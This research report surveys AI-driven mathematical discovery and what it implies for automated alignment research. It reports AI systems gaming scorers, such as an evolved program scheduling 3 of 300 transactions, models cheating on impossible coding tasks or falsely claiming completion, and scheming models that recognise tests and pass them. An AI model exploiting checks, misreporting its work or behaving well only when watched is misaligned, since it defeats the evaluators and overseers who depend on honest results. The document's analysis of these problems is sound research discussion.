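Oved and colleagues' figures suggest that the accounting matters less than they imply when they conclude that evolution's advantage is often "an accounting artifact". With equal numbers of proposals, evolution's lead was already 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs, and counting tokens instead reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%. Removing the cheating programs had a much larger effect.

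The worst case was transaction scheduling, where the program had to order three batches of 100 transactions. The scorer checked for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, one from each batch, and scored 406% higher than the best independent sample. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, AdaEvolve's lead fell to 2%.

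The formula for repeated runs applies to exploits as well as discoveries. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs on this task ended with the one-transaction trick. If each run has a 5% chance of finding an exploit, the chance of finding at least one is 40% in ten runs and 90% in 45. Choosing the program with the highest score then means choosing the exploit over every legitimate program. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the trick.

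The researchers point out that the comparison also favours sampling in one respect, because it stops when the independent samples run out, and by then evolution has used only about a fifth of its recorded tokens. Doubling the number of samples just before that point improved the best score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task, while evolution was still improving. The measured leads are therefore lower bounds on the leads evolution could achieve with more compute.

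A small difference in score can also determine whether a result is a discovery. In circle packing, where the score is the sum of the circles' radii, the best human packing scored 2.6340 and the best evolved packing in these runs scored 2.6360, less than 0.1% more. Evolution led independent sampling by 4%, so the best independent sample scored no more than about 2.55. A 4% gap may not matter to a practitioner who needs a good schedule, but it left sampling well short of a record packing.

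How much evolution helps also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's lead at equal tokens was 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and 1% to 7% on circle packing, much as before. On the three computer-systems tasks, evolution's average lead was 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but about 2% with GPT-5 mini.

Other comparisons do not settle the question. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on nine problems about mathematical bounds. A simple sampling method that builds on earlier attempts matched or beat it on most of them, and the sampling methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. But *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) reports an evolutionary method that found or tied for the best bound on every problem tested against the same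 kinds of baseline. Each method could propose 5,000 programs. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of software for mobile networks, also gave each method the same number of proposals. Evolution improved throughout its 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. Sampling might have done better in both studies if the methods had been given equal numbers of tokens instead.

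### How to spend a fixed budget

A fixed budget can cover a few long runs or many short ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same three methods, found no general rule for how to divide it. On PRISM, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps.

The number of runs also changed which method appeared to be best. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last when the researchers compared single runs but first when they compared the best of 40. Papers in this field often report one run per method, so a second group could easily reach the opposite ranking by doing more runs. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), the IBM team likewise found that no search set-up won everywhere when budgets were equal.

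In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present CostAda, a system that takes cost into account as it searches. It develops several groups of programs and gives a step less credit if the same gain cost more to achieve. They also prove how badly a search that ignores cost can do. Suppose a search has ten directions to explore, every step in any of them improves the result equally, and steps in nine of them cost ten times as much as steps in the tenth. In the worst case, a search that ignores cost achieves only about 20% of the possible improvement.

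In tests on eight tasks with two models, CostAda had the best average final result in all 16 combinations. In 13 of them, it matched the better of the two other methods, AdaEvolve and EvoX, with at most half the budget. One of its circle-packing runs reached 2.6360 on a budget of about $1. But the researchers made only three runs per setting. They also did not compare CostAda with independent sampling, so it may be a cheaper form of evolutionary search without being the cheapest way to search.

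### What a better model adds

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 15 language models into the same evolutionary loop to isolate the effect of the model. They tested each model on eight tasks, including planning short routes and finding equations that fit data. Models that gave better answers without search usually got better final results, but some models with nearly equal initial skill got very different final results.

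The best predictor of final results was how often a model improved on the best answer so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation as initial skill did. Successful models tended to make frequent small improvements to good answers, and producing more unusual answers did not help by itself. The finding is partly circular, because a run that keeps improving on its best answer will end with a good one. The researchers also mixed models to change how well a search refined its answers, and the results changed in the expected direction, which is better evidence of a cause. But the models were old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and none of the tasks was an open mathematical problem.

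A better model can have a chance of solving open problems that looked out of reach for weaker ones. Under Epoch AI's nominal limit of $300 per problem, Astra solved two Erdős problems that four other models failed to solve. Spending more on attempts with the weaker models might also have solved them, but nobody has run those models long enough to find out.

Many comparisons in this field change several things at once. AlphaEvolve needed roughly a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch, but it used both a different model and a different search method. Researchers tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed and found that both changes contributed, but the tests don't show how much of the reduction came from each.

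### The claim of 2,100 calls instead of two million

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tried to replace large-scale search with something closer to the scientific method. An agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write a program, test it and explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores before trying again. The task was to find short recurring patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the agent's program averaged 0.842 over 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool.

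Smith points out that this took about 2,100 calls to the language model, while FunSearch needed two million programs to find one large admissible set. But the tasks were completely different, and Smith's calls averaged 106,000 tokens each, for a total of 229 million. If FunSearch used 1,000 tokens per program, it used about nine times as many tokens as Smith's search, compared with almost a thousand times as many calls. The difference in cost was modest, at a few hundred dollars for Smith's search and $800 to $1,400 for FunSearch's. Smith's agent also used a much newer model.

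Smith tested whether the scientific method had helped and found that it had not. He ran ten versions of the agent, most with part of the procedure removed, and gave each run 15 attempts. For comparison, he had the same model write separate programs without learning from earlier attempts, and calculated how good the best of 15 would be.

| Method | Average best score after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.79 |
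| Best of 15 separate programs | 0.85 |
| Simple loop showing the task and the last attempt | 0.89 |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat separate programs. The full procedure did worse than the separate programs and used seven to eight times as many tokens, mostly to reread its own notes. Its predictions were also poor, and fewer than half of the scores fell within the predicted range.

The scores in the table come from a small artificial test, and the simple loop's advantage disappeared when Smith rescored the programs on 53 sets of real DNA. The best program from any version of the agent scored 0.877, and the best separate program scored 0.876. In one run, the score on real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept improving its score on the artificial test.

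Selecting the top scorer from more programs could do the same damage without any loop. In one of Smith's two collections of separate programs, the top scorer from a larger number did worse on real data, on average, because it had exploited the artificial test. In the other, choosing from more programs helped until the gains levelled off.

Smith concludes that the agents were sampling and recombining what the model had learned in training, not reasoning their way to new knowledge. His experiment supports this for one model on one task where standard methods were already good. It is weaker evidence about open mathematical problems, where a record may take a long chain of improvements. Evolution's lead on the Heilbronn problem suggests that building on earlier attempts can help a lot when such a chain exists.

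### Has anyone measured a law of discovery?

Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between compute and scores. Stroebl and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the share of tasks a model solved at least once grew predictably as the number of attempts rose by several orders of magnitude. But those tasks had known answers. Nobody appears to have measured a similar relationship between compute and the number of new mathematical results that people accept.

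Several papers propose scaling laws for discovery. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) hypothesizes that discovery might grow with the number and ability of automated scientists. *NOVA* (2026) derives a formula in which, under its assumptions, the total compute needed for D discoveries grows in proportion to D^α. If α is 1, doubling the compute doubles the number of discoveries. If α is 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as much compute, because the system finds the easiest ones early. With α at 2, compute that doubled every year would double the number of discoveries only every two years. Nobody has measured α for open problems in mathematics.

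The closest measurements come from narrower settings. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) counts the equations that a program finds in small artificial systems. The number rises quickly at first and then levels off, but a curve fitted to one system does not predict another. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues reported that discoveries of new neural network designs grew in direct proportion to compute. Improvements in these designs are much easier to count than advances in pure mathematics because benchmarks can rank them.

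*From Search to Research* (2026), a study of automated research on financial markets, argues that extra compute helps only if the system turns its experimental results into useful revisions. Researchers also have to judge those revisions on data that did not guide the search, because a trading rule that fits past prices perfectly may be worthless next year.

A similar measurement in mathematics would need a fixed list of open problems, several budgets and one unchanged model. It would also need a record of every failure and time for experts to check whether the results were new. Epoch AI's Erdős test has a fixed list and reports failures, but its main comparison used only one budget. OpenAI has measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of compute, but that is a single problem, chosen after a model had already solved it. The 130 billion output tokens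 used on Navier–Stokes give only one data point, and OpenAI has not reported what the same model could do with a tenth as many.

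## What the cases share, and whether they differ in kind from exhaustive search

The table gives short answers to the report's five questions for each main case.

| Case | What the system searched | What checked the result | What people supplied | Cost | New idea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | colourings around nearly 1,500 arrangements | a second program, later a proof checker | the reduction and the list | 1,200 computer hours | yes, from people |
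| Pythagorean triples | colourings, in a million cases | proof-checking programs | the formula and the rule for splitting it | two days on 800 cores | no |
| Plane of order 10 | partial planes | later searches by other programs | a theorem about four counts | over two years of machine time | yes, from people |
| Robbins conjecture | chains of equations | a simple checker, and people | a reduction and the search settings | five processor-weeks | little |
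| FunSearch on cap sets | short functions | scorer | the rest of the program | about $1,000 per large experiment | a symmetry, which people noticed |
| AlphaEvolve on 67 problems | programs | scorers | scorers, first programs, hints | as little as a few dollars | mostly new combinations |
| 700 Erdős problems | written proofs | the agent, then experts | the list and the grading | unclear | minor at most |
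| 68 harder Erdős problems | Lean proofs | Lean and Comparator | the formal statements | $220,000 for five solutions | some short, unexpected proofs |
| Unit distances | written proofs | mathematicians | a collection of problems | unclear | a link between fields |
| Navier–Stokes | written proofs, then Lean | Lean | choice of problems, sharing of findings | $6–10 million (estimate) | perhaps a new combination |
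| Yang–Mills existence | written proofs, then Lean | Lean, with physicists checking the statement | Balaban's techniques | unclear | disputed |
| Riemann hypothesis | lines of argument, then Lean | several kernels | Alpöge's plan | unclear | apparently a link between fields |
| Ten alignment failures | training methods | benchmarks, some hidden | the tests | $4 per agent-hour | rarely, unless required |
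| Two AI research questions | experiments and papers | the original authors | the questions | up to $3,000 each in model use | none the reviewers accepted |

In every case people chose the problem and decided what would count as a solution. The cases differ most in where the decisive idea came from. In the exhaustive searches, people had it before the main computation started, while with FunSearch they found it in the output. A model supplied the idea in the unit distance proof and, if Alpöge's account is right, at least part of it in the Riemann proof.

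The resources spent on a result are a poor guide to its novelty. GPT-6 Astra's short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture cost $363, while a two-day computation on 800 processor cores for the Pythagorean triples problem produced no idea that anyone could use elsewhere.

### Continuity and difference

One can reasonably argue that nothing fundamental has changed. People still state the problem and decide how to check answers, and the machine still works through candidates that mostly fail. The older projects also included trial and error of the modern kind, as when Appel and Haken kept revising their discharging procedure. The programs AlphaEvolve writes often run an ordinary numerical search through millions of candidates. The output can be too long to read in both periods, so Tymoczko's objection to the four-colour proof also applies to a 17-million-line proof.

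However, the comparison of lengths is weaker than it looks, because most of the Riemann proof's length turned out to be unnecessary, while the Pythagorean triples record is long because it has to rule out every case.

A more important difference is that nobody can list all possible proofs of the Riemann hypothesis in advance and check them all. The Pythagorean triples search proved its theorem by ruling out every possible colouring of the integers up to 7,825, but Astra's failure on an Erdős problem showed nothing about the problem.

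Recent systems are also more general. OpenAI tried one model on about 4,000 problems, while Lam's program could search only for a plane of order 10. SAT solvers are general too, and researchers used them on both the triples and the plane. But experts had to turn each problem into a suitable formula, whereas a language model can start from an ordinary description.

A language model has also learned a great deal of mathematics, while a SAT solver has only its formula, so it is unclear how much the model merely retrieves. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test called First Proof that partly answers this question. Mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. For seven of the ten, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that expert referees passed. The systems could not have copied the mathematicians'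 solutions, though they could still have relied on published methods.

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter test, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes. He calls it the AlphaZero Test, after the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from their rules alone. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the coefficients one gets by multiplying out

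x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴… = x − 24x² + 252x³ − …

For every prime p, the coefficient of xᵖ should be no larger than 2p^(11/2), ignoring its sign. For p = 3, the coefficient is 252 and the limit is about 842. Pierre Deligne completed a proof of this bound in the 1970s using advanced algebraic geometry. A prover that passed Sarnak's test would have to reinvent much of that theory or find a way around it. None of the cases in the table comes close to this, because every language model in them started with a large part of the existing literature.

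### The Robbins proof as an intermediate case

Several of these differences already existed in 1996 in McCune's program EQP, a general prover for problems about equations. It had no list of cases to complete, and a failed search proved nothing.

EQP did not work alone either. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the proof came after fourteen searches, each lasting several days and using different settings. In a statement reprinted by Mathesis Universalis (1997), McCune wrote that solving the problem was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He repeatedly ran the program, studied the output and adjusted the settings. OpenAI's staff played a similar role in the Navier–Stokes project by passing findings from one group of agents to another.

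But EQP derived every equation by a valid rule, so its intermediate results could be useless but never false. A language model can propose a false step, so its proofs need a separate check. EQP also chose its next step by fixed rules, such as a limit on the length of equations, and had not learned from other proofs. So if today's systems differ in kind from EQP as well as from exhaustive search, the difference must lie mainly in what the language model proposes.

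### Does the model contribute ideas or only variation?

The most direct evidence comes from Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems similar to AlphaEvolve, using five language models. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, including circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, and the other ten came from programming contests. Each run had 100 steps, and the researchers kept every prompt and score and all 10,672 programs.

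They sorted the edits into nine types, with a language model doing most of the labelling. Some edits changed only a number, such as how quickly a search settles down, while others changed the method. One of these replaced a 14-sided polygon with two seven-sided ones that shared a centre. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched exactly for 74.5% of the edits.

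Adjusting numbers was the most common type of edit, but not the most likely to raise the score. Replacing a central part of the method had about 1.6 times the odds of raising it, and adding or removing an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds. The second figure is less reliable because it is based on only 104 edits and the labelling model did poorly on that type.

The systems also re-added code they had deleted. In the typical run, about 30% of the lines added to a program were identical to lines deleted earlier in its ancestry, usually about five steps before. The best final program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the search went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

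To measure how much of the progress came from tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and let an ordinary optimiser adjust their numbers without changing the method. With only 24 trials each, the optimiser improved 22 of the 36. The tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run in 13 of the 15 cases where they could compare the two. On one version of the Heilbronn problem, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

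This suggests that a conventional optimiser could do much of the later work in such runs. The optimiser started from methods the language model had already developed, so the result does not show that the model is unnecessary.

The researchers also reran the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical new program reached 76% of the breakthrough's score. They conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible, but this figure alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If the starting program scored 0.8 and the breakthrough scored 1, a repeat that scores 0.76 has recovered none of the gain.

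In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alexander Novikov of the FunSearch team says that the models of the time had no advanced knowledge of the cap set problem, and that "the creativity was a product of hill climbing in the code space". Hill climbing means keeping changes that raise the score, so his account fits the picture of many small variations. But random edits did much worse than the language model in FunSearch's own tests, so even that early model proposed better variations than chance.

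For constructions, the model seems to contribute a few useful changes of method and a lot of tuning. The study provides little evidence about proofs, because none of its tasks required one and a run of 100 steps is tiny compared with OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Boden (2009) distinguishes three ways of producing a new idea, which can be used to sort these contributions. Combination joins familiar ideas that people had not connected, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration searches a "conceptual space", such as a style of painting or a chemical theory, without changing the rules that define it. Transformation changes one of those rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Her example is August Kekulé's suggestion that benzene is a ring, when chemists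 had assumed such molecules were strings of carbon atoms.

The exhaustive searches are pure exploration, and so are most of the results from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. The unit distance proof and, apparently, the Riemann proof are combinations, because they join known tools from different fields. Of the results in this report, Lu's claimed bound for cap sets may come closest to a transformation, because it drops the rule that the small building blocks must contain no lines. FunSearch's switch to symmetric sets is not a transformation, because it narrowed the search space without allowing anything new.

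Boden writes that most of what creative scientists do is exploration, and that Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it, and she does not treat it as second-rate. She also thought combination was the hardest type of creativity for computers, because they lacked the rich store of knowledge that people use to pick worthwhile combinations. Language models now have such a store, at least in mathematics, which may explain why several of the strongest results of 2026 are combinations.

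She also distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. On the Erdős problems, Aletheia seemed to have worked out four answers that people later found were already in print. These were at best new to the agent, and not even that if it had absorbed them in training.

Boden's main distinction, between exploring a space and transforming it, works less well in mathematics, because the answer depends on how the space is defined. If it contains everything that follows from the standard axioms, every proof is exploration, even the most original. If it contains only the methods that geometers normally used on distances in the plane, the unit distance proof transformed it. Boden says there is no clear line between exploring and transforming, since even a trivial change of rule allows something new. Someone has to judge whether the change is fundamental, which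 was the original question about insight.

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, tries to draw a firmer distinction. He argues that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for objects of a type that the problem has already named, such as a set or an algorithm. In 1936, by contrast, Alan Turing had to see that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object before he could prove anything about computation. Gangloff argues that if current systems only recombine existing pieces within a fixed type, no amount of time will let them take such a step. He acknowledges that whether they are limited in this way remains open.

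When he wrote in August 2026, he could say that nearly all the main results of AI-assisted mathematics were constructions. That is no longer true, because the Riemann and Erdős–Sós proofs establish that something holds in every case. His argument is also weaker for systems that write proofs, because a Lean file can define new concepts as well as use old ones. A search among such files could therefore reach a concept that nobody has thought of, though a model might not find a useful one.

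But no case in the table shows a system choosing a new subject to study, as Turing did. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on discovery in the age of AI, also asks whether AI can create new conjectures and fields. Its answer is more open than Gangloff's. It argues that solving open problems already takes creativity, and that new fields might be built up from such steps.

### Proof digestion

A proof can establish a new result without improving people's understanding of the problem. Anyone can follow each step of the Robbins proof, but the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reported in an article written around 2000 that mathematicians had studied it carefully and gained little insight into the problem.

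Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work that turns a correct proof into shared understanding. It includes explaining the proof, refereeing and publishing it, and finally what he calls canonicalisation. At that stage, mathematicians find the natural setting for the result and the right proof of it, which is often not the first one, and put both into the textbooks. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

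He argues that mathematicians could once use solved problems as a rough measure of progress because the other benefits usually followed. Solving a hard problem often meant inventing a technique, which students then learned and applied elsewhere. AI can produce the solution without those benefits. He therefore suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when it appeared, since Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered parts of it.

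Better machine writing would help only partly. Tao points out that human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which readers can use to see where to slow down. A polished machine-written proof may present hard and routine steps equally smoothly, which would make it hard to learn from even if it is easy to read.

Explanation can come after discovery, and in several cases it has. For the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, it began quickly. Alpöge announced the counterexample on 20 July 2026 and credited Claude Fable with work that led to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published an independent computer check, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the next day. On the same day, Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog. In *Jacobian Conjecture*,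 Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen later showed that simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but they could not explain the coefficients. For FunSearch's cap set, it took almost three years for Holden to find a general method, and he did so with the help of an AI model, so machines can assist with explanation too.

The four-colour theorem is a reason not to rely on this. Mathematicians have had fifty years to simplify its proof, and it still needs a computer. The reply also assumes that somebody will do the work of explaining the proofs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that the cost of formal verification has fallen by four orders of magnitude, but the cost of explanation has not fallen nearly as fast. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp,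 to claim a theorem before they have written it up properly. If most of the credit goes to whoever is first, few people have a reason to spend a year explaining somebody else's proof. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs.

Neglecting this work could eventually slow discovery as well. Tao notes that AI systems learned from theories that people had spent centuries rebuilding and simplifying. The unit distance proof relied on class field towers, which number theorists had long ago made into a standard tool. If mathematicians don't digest new proofs, later models and mathematicians may have fewer such tools to combine.

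## What the mathematical results imply for AI alignment research

Several plans for making advanced AI safe depend on AI systems doing most of the research. The proofs of autumn 2026 appear to support these plans.

1. AI labour at scale has solved problems that people could not solve.
2. AI alignment contains problems that people have not been able to solve.
3. So AI labour at scale may solve those problems too.

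The word "may" makes the conclusion easy to accept but not very informative. How likely it is depends on how closely alignment problems resemble the mathematical ones.

### How well the premises hold

The Riemann proof made the first premise much stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance. Before the proof, he wrote, one could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his post in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

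"Could not" is still too strong for some of the other results. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros of the zeta function in a strip of fixed width. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the proof used many things that people "had toyed with" but not managed to put together, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). At first glance, he thought the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis was quite different.

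It is also unclear how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once on Navier–Stokes, but the solutions in its October release took an average of about three hours of computing each, mostly from a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026). The results so far are better evidence of what a strong model can do with a well-posed problem than of how much thousands of extra copies help.

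The second premise is true, but alignment researchers, unlike mathematicians, often lack an agreed statement of what a solution would have to show. Mathematicians could agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says without knowing how to prove it. Alignment researchers also can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains that they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the system they care about. So people may have trouble recognising a solution to alignment as well as finding one.

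### Leike and Carlsmith on automating the research

The alignment researcher Jan Leike set out an early version of the hopeful position in December 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that people need only a "minimal viable product", an automated researcher that helps them make progress faster, rather than a once-and-for-all solution to alignment. AI would then produce most of the work and people would evaluate it, which he claimed was a lot easier than producing it.

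By July 2023 Leike was co-leading a new team at OpenAI, which had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he explained that the team planned to train an AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One of the main tasks was to align the automated researcher itself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, he again said he was optimistic partly because evaluating work is easier than producing it. He made the same claim about academic research in general in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, but acknowledged that nobody really knew how well the proposed methods of supervision would work.

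The Riemann proof is an extreme example of the gap that Leike relies on, between the difficulty of generating an answer and the difficulty of evaluating it. Nobody had found a proof in 167 years, and volunteers confirmed this one in a day. Evaluation is not always easier than generation, though. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. A supporter of Leike's view could reply that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program, since a customer can ask for a different one if it isn't obvious why the first would stop. Mathematicians do much the same when they refuse to read a machine-written proof until they get a version in Lean.

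This reply works for alignment only if at least one good solution is easy to check. Otherwise, people who insist on an easy check will have no solution they can accept.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more cautious. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes automating this research as an especially important use of AI labour and examines how it could fail. In a talk at Anthropic the same month, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he was most hopeful about research that experiments or formal methods can check. That research could then help people automate the conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate, so his plan doesn't require all alignment research to be easy to check from the start.

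Carlsmith also notes that other fields have trouble evaluating research, but he takes only limited comfort from this. In a comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader gives a reason to worry about alignment in particular. Companies can judge AI capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, and they can usually try again after a failure. Alignment research depends on fallible human judgement, and some failures may be impossible to undo. Automation could therefore speed up both kinds of research and still leave alignment further behind.

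### Yudkowsky and Wentworth on checking the research

Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth doubt that people could evaluate an AI's alignment research well enough. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* summarises their concern as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves. If they train a system on their own attempts, it may repeat their mistakes, and grading its results may be nearly as hard as producing them.

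The essay's example is a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about how suddenly AI capabilities would take off. Many informed people could not tell who was right. An AI system could produce any number of reasonable arguments like those on either side, and readers still would not know which to believe.

Wentworth says that delegating alignment research is like hiring an expert in a field the client doesn't understand. The expert might hide faults in the work, but the arrangement can also fail when everyone is honest. The client and the expert may wrongly think they understand each other, or the expert may ignore a confused request and guess wrong about what the client wants. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck, in which case hiring a thousand more experts would not help much.

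Yet people routinely and successfully delegate work they could not do themselves. Someone who knows nothing about wiring can see whether the lights come on, and can pay an inspector to look for hidden faults. Clients can also learn enough to ask better questions.

The mathematical record supports parts of both arguments. Models that learned mostly from human mathematics found proofs that no person had found, so training on human work does not limit a system to what people can already do. Alpöge had not mastered all of the Riemann argument, but this did not affect the proof's validity. On the Erdős problems, however, misunderstandings led Aletheia to give many valid answers to questions Erdős had not meant to ask, much like Wentworth's honest expert with an unclear request.

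Soon after the Riemann proof's release on 20 November 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which he thought unfortunately included making AI better at making AI. He compared the result to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The material might not be ready for a weapon, but the process might soon produce material that was.

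He accepts the case for scale wherever a reliable test exists. He does not say whether alignment research has such tests, so his comment does not answer the earlier objection. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. If so, it would be uncertain whether success in mathematics carries over even to testable alignment work.

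### Alignment work that a program can score

Leike places research tasks on a spectrum from "crisp", where success is easy to verify, to "fuzzy", where even experts may disagree. Alignment research includes tasks from both ends.

One fairly well-defined alignment problem is how to stop a model from cheating on programming tests. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat 45% of the time when a coding task is impossible, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Researchers can measure these rates, try many ways to lower them and keep whatever works. Anthropic's automated researchers did this successfully for ten kinds of bad behaviour.

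This resembles AlphaEvolve's search for constructions and has the same main weakness. AlphaEvolve's functions had spikes that the scorer missed, and a retrained model might behave well only in situations that look like the test. More hidden tests make this less likely, but a low rate of cheating on every available test doesn't show how the model would behave if the stakes were much higher and it believed nobody was watching.

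### Formal results that may miss the real aim

Some researchers hope to prove results about AI systems instead of relying on tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with eight employees, wants a mathematical way to estimate the chance that a model will do something very rare but disastrous. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* retells a New York Times report on ARC and its researcher Mike Winer.

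Ordinary tests are poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it, yet it would happen about a thousand times in a billion uses. ARC starts from the idea that surprising regularities have causes. For example, if a coin lands on the same side a thousand times in a row, there is almost certainly a reason. ARC hopes to find the reasons for a model's behaviour in its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and use them to estimate risks too rare to observe.

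Winer began with simplified networks much smaller than real models. He had a conjecture about them that he could not prove, so he asked ChatGPT to state it precisely. It produced two pages of mathematics in 77 seconds. He then asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture without using tricks to get around the spirit of the problem. It replied that the statement he wanted was plausibly true and added several pages of unfinished arguments. After he told it to try harder, it worked for more than two hours. He later asked it to look more persistently for counterexamples.

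Winer's warning about tricks addresses the same problem as a statement check. The closest mathematical case is Yang–Mills, where OpenAI's theorem was at first too weak to show that the theory it described was the right one. A theorem about a small network with random inputs could be correct and still have little bearing on a large model answering people's requests.

The written explanation of a formal result can also differ from it. When Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. Engineers might rely on the written argument for a safety theorem to decide which other models the theorem covers, and a mismatch could mislead them.

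Still, progress in mathematics will probably help alignment most directly through formal work. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, and Andrew Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It plans to hire dozens of theorists from mathematics, physics and computer science, and has $10 million in initial funding, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. Such theorists could help choose statements that would matter if they were true, which a proof checker can't do. Winer himself puts ARC's chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe at 1%.

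### Conceptual questions that only experts can judge

Deciding what a collection of evidence shows is some of the hardest alignment work to check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an overall safety assessment that estimates how likely a new model is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The assessment might combine many tests, and the main difficulty is that different tests can fail for the same reason.

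Suppose that people initially think a model has a 50% chance of scheming. It then passes three tests, each of which a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes 10% of the time. If a scheming model's results on the three tests are independent, it would pass them all only once in a thousand tries, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if the same 10% of scheming models pass every test because they can recognise tests, the chance is still about 9%. Even if AI agents could easily run a hundred more tests with the same flaw, passing them would not lower that chance.

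Every test result is accurate in both calculations, which differ only in the judgement about how the tests are related. Mathematical proof does not have this problem. If each step of a Lean proof is valid, the whole proof is valid, whether it has a hundred lines or 17 million. This is an important reason why huge amounts of machine labour can produce a reliable theorem but might not produce a reliable safety assessment.

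Aletheia's first answer to Erdős Problem 1051 is a closer mathematical comparison, because the expert graders could not agree on it. The team could use an answer from another run instead. Experts may disagree about every version of a safety assessment, and there may be no clearer argument to use in its place.

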